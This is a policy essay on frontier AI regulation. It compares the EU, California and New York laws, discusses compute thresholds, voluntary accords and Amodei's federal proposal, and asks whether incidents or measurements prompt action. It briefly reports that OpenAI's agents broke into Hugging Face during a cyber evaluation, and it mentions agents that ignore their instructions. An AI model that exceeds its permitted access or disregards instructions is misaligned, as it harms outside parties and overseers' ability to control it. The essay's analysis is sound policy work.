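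Internal reorganisations can matter as much as the wording of the rules. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

### What the laws require

The EU, California and New York have turned parts of these promises into legal duties. The EU's AI Act sets general requirements, and a voluntary code of practice gives companies a detailed way to meet them.

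| | EU AI Act and code | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Trigger | 10^25 training operations, or a decision by the European Commission | 10^26 operations; the main duties also require revenue above $500 million | 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
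| Outside audit | Outside evaluators expected, with exceptions | Not required | Not required |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Updating | Commission can change the compute limit | Officials recommend changes yearly, legislature decides | A new state office can write detailed rules |

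The EU's law goes furthest. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks, and the Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. California's law focuses on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any important change within 30 days. They can no longer drop a published commitment without explanation, but they can still comply by following a weak framework.

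For a company with revenue of $20 billion a year, the maximum fine is $600 million in the EU and $1 million in California, which the company takes in every 26 minutes or so. A small fine may still be enough to make a company file a report, since filing costs little and a public violation is embarrassing, but it is unlikely to stop a profitable release.

Short reporting deadlines are useful only if the law counts the right events as incidents. California's law counts misuse mainly once a catastrophic risk has caused harm. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Anthropic's five biological cases probably wouldn't qualify, because they led to no known injuries. Incident reports are therefore lagging indicators, like the counts of attacks that governments already publish.

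Other duties provide more useful early evidence. California requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic's risk reports seem broadly consistent with these summaries and the reports the EU's code expects. Internal use matters because a rule that applies only at release can come too late. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) points out that people inside a company can misuse a model, and outsiders can steal it, before the public has access.

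#### A voluntary accord and a fight over state laws

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Unlike the California and New York laws, the accord calls for an auditor, but no court can enforce it. Anthropic's Dario Amodei welcomed the accord. But according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he argues that one company breaking its voluntary commitments would be enough to endanger the public.

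Federal officials have also tried to limit what the states can do. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI rules from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asking for federal legislation to override many of them. The order can't repeal a state law by itself. Companies that operate across the country have a reasonable complaint about conflicting rules, and more states could add their own. Illinois lawmakers, for example, took up a bill, SB 315. But if a federal law overrode the state laws and put little in their place, the first step toward tighter rules would be lost.

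In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed a federal law that would add the higher steps. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test frontier models. If a model's abilities passed certain limits and its safeguards had not improved to match, the law could block its training or deployment. States could still set stricter rules, and companies that complied would remain liable for harm they caused. Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI 'speed limits', delays next frontier model* that Congress could take up the proposal when its new term begins in January.

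### How a fixed limit ages

The EU, California and New York all use training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, to decide which models need attention. Developers can estimate the figure before training starts, and inspectors can check it against records. Compute was also once a fair guide to a model's ability.

The connection weakens as training methods improve. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, the time until a result needs only a tenth as much compute is:

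years = log(10) / log(g)

The computation needed to produce a given AI ability falls tenfold in 2.1 years if efficiency triples annually, and in 1.3 years if it improves sixfold annually. California's law took effect in January 2026. An ability that took 10^26 operations to produce then might take only 10^25 by some point between spring 2027 and early 2028, so a model with that ability could be well below the state's limit.

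The calculation leaves out improvements after training. A developer can give a model more time to reason, connect it to better tools, or train a small model on a large one's answers. All of these can make a model more capable with little extra training compute.

A fixed limit can also cover too many models, because ordinary ones pass it as companies spend more on training. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above the EU's limit of 10^25 operations. The limit can therefore miss a small, dangerous model while adding paperwork for a large one well behind the frontier.

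One remedy is to keep lowering the limit. The Commission can do this without a new law, but in California officials can only advise the legislature, which must make the change itself. Even with yearly reviews, the limit would be out of date by a factor of three to six just before each change. Lowering it to keep covering the same ability would also soon become impractical. If training efficiency improved sixfold a year, a limit of 10^26 would have to fall to about 5 × 10^23 within three years. Many more companies could afford training runs of that size, so regulators would have far more developers to watch, and by then the ability would probably have spread anyway.

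Another remedy is to define the frontier by what models can do. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh do this in their own report, which sets no compute threshold. This definition fits the purpose of the rules better, but a developer can't measure the abilities of a model it hasn't trained yet. Test scores also depend on how much effort testers put in, and the tests become too easy.

OpenAI has proposed a plan between the two, under which developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before a model passed an agreed limit. These limits could move as safety methods improved. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the company wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Lower values mean better predictions. A model with a perplexity of 4 is, on average, about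 as uncertain as someone choosing between four equally likely options.

Perplexity can keep falling after a model has mastered a particular exam, so it can track progress for longer than the exam score can. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. The second flaw would matter for misuse, because switching on reasoning can raise a model's hacking score without changing its parameters. OpenAI also leaves open who would enforce the limits.

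Anthropic's policy avoids fixed numbers in another way, by recommending that a developer make a "strong argument" that its model won't make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. This standard can survive changes in technology, but Anthropic admits that one company's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. Judging whether an argument is strong also takes experts and time, and will probably lead to disputes, while an inspector can check in an afternoon whether a training run passed 10^26 operations.

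The most practical approach is to use compute as an easy first filter, then use tests to decide what happens next. The EU's law already works somewhat like this, since the Commission can include a model below the compute limit and a developer can argue that a model above it doesn't pose the risks the law is meant to address. Errors in setting the limit then matter less, if regulators have enough skilled staff to notice the exceptions.

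### Do measurements or events drive action?

A trigger is useful only if people act when a model reaches it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was responding to a measurement and an incident at almost the same time, so its decisions allow a rough comparison of the two responses.

OpenAI paused some internal work in August, before it had confirmed GPT-6 Astra's Critical rating for hacking. That rating requires stronger safeguards, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, so when the company released Astra, it gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full cyber abilities, Axios reported.

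In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation. No person had misused them, but the incident changed policy far beyond one model. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company paused some training for two weeks, kept its largest planned training run on hold, and began rewriting the Preparedness Framework. In October, after growing scrutiny over the break-in, it reorganised the document that describes how its models should behave, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it was training frontier models without live internet access and had introduced safety cases, structured arguments that a model is safe enough for its next stage. It had also held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra.

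The two causes overlap, since OpenAI announced the August changes after both the break-in and the early finding about Astra, and said the changes were not simply a reaction to the break-in. Still, the responses look different, because the rating led mainly to measures for Astra that OpenAI had planned in advance, while the break-in led to promises about how the company trains, tests and monitors its models generally.

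Political scientists have studied why the same danger gets more attention after an incident. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard, 2020) describes creeping crises, which are threats to something a society values or depends on that develop over a long period and become visible through smaller events along the way. Public attention comes and goes, and the authorities do too little. In an ordinary crisis, such as a flood, everyone can see that the emergency has started and that someone must act. In a creeping crisis, there is no obvious day for officials to stop their other work, even though experts may have understood the danger for years.

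AI misuse fits this description well. The spying campaign of late 2025 and the break-ins at Mexican government agencies were smaller events of the kind Boin and colleagues describe, and each attracted attention for a while. The Hugging Face break-in had a known date, a victim and a company that had to explain what happened, whereas a new test score has no victim and people can reasonably disagree about what it means.

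Measurements have sometimes been enough to prompt tighter precautions without a disaster. Developers strengthened their biological safeguards in 2025 although no outbreak had occurred. In the United States, the Trump administration had abolished AI security reviews but later arranged to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release. TechTarget's *News brief* says the administration reconsidered after Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous to release because of its skill at finding software flaws. No disaster had happened in this case either, but a company's refusal to sell its best product is a dramatic event, and it probably persuaded more officials than the scores behind the decision would have.

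A published report can work in the same way. After Anthropic described its five biological cases in September, Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that global rules were "really needed", according to Axadle Times. The scientists had already been working for months, and publication gave politicians something to respond to.

These examples suggest that measurements lead to action when someone has already decided how to respond and can act alone. OpenAI could restrict its own model based on its own rating. New laws and agreements between rivals require many people to agree at once, and an incident helps them do so.

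Relying on incidents to prompt new rules has two drawbacks. First, people tend to guard only against a repeat of what just happened. Cutting a training system off from the internet protects outsiders from an AI agent that ignores its instructions, but not from a customer who misuses a released model or a criminal who runs an open-weight one. Second, the rules have to wait for an incident, and that delay is worse in biology, where the first unmistakable event could be an epidemic. Lawmakers could reduce both problems by drafting rules while attention is low and tying them to measurements, so that a smaller incident is enough to get them passed.

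### The case against early rules

The strictest steps would affect many people who have done nothing wrong. A false alarm can block a vaccine researcher's questions or delay a useful medical tool. A law that treated every company statement that it "cannot rule out" a risk as proof of danger would punish companies for admitting uncertainty. It might also discourage them from looking for problems, much as Anthropic's old policy gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold.

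These are good arguments for starting with disclosure, which does little harm if the alarm is false. A rule could also expire after two years unless officials renewed it based on new evidence, so that a mistaken restriction wouldn't become permanent by default. To protect companies that report bad news, a law could make the penalty for hiding a test result much larger than the cost of the safeguards it would trigger.

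Safeguards can also be expensive for the company. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. Extra tests also slow releases, which OpenAI accepts in exchange for more confidence. A company that takes on this overhead and delay while its competitors don't will lose business. This is a reason for common rules, and also why a developer that already has the safeguards may want them to become law.

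The argument about foreign competition is harder to answer. Amodei estimates that American frontier companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. He also wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors. A 90-day wait equals a quarter to a half of that lead, although the actual loss would be smaller because other work could continue. Trump has used the risk of China catching up to argue for lighter rules. Amodei proposes combining domestic rules with tighter controls on exports of chips and chip-making equipment, so that American companies have time to be more careful. Whether that works depends on enforcement abroad, which no safety regulator controls.

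Smaller companies have a different complaint. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, who says regulating frontier developers would let incumbents write the rules and keep others out. Large companies can afford lawyers and auditors more easily than newcomers can. Anthropic had gone public less than two weeks before Amodei's essay.

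The revenue limits in California and New York answer part of this objection, since most start-ups earn far less than $500 million a year. Anthropic's policy also says that regulators should spare smaller developers unnecessary work. But an exemption based on revenue leaves a gap, because a small company could release a very capable open-weight model that nobody can recall. A government could narrow the gap by requiring small developers of highly capable models to run only a few tests for the most dangerous abilities, and by paying for those tests itself.

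Le Pogam also objects that Amodei has a detailed plan for controlling AI but none for controlling the officials who could stop it. An agency with the power to block a model could favour particular companies or give in to political pressure. Published triggers, written reasons and a right of appeal would limit that power, but they would also make the rules slower to change and so make it harder to keep up with the technology.

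It may be too early to know what good rules look like. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds no stable scientific consensus and says that new safety practices often conflict with established risk management. Anthropic's abandoned testing schedule and safety margin show how quickly a precise requirement can become a bad one. But a legislature can require developers to test for biological and cyber misuse without choosing the tests, and leave the details to a code that experts revise every few months. The EU divides its rules between the Act and its code in this way.

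Other critics think gradual rules are too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI too powerful for people to control. Amodei replies that stopping development is neither feasible nor desirable. Their dispute is mainly about losing control of future systems. A ban on systems more capable than today's would also prevent some future risk of misuse, but criminals could keep using the open-weight models they already have.
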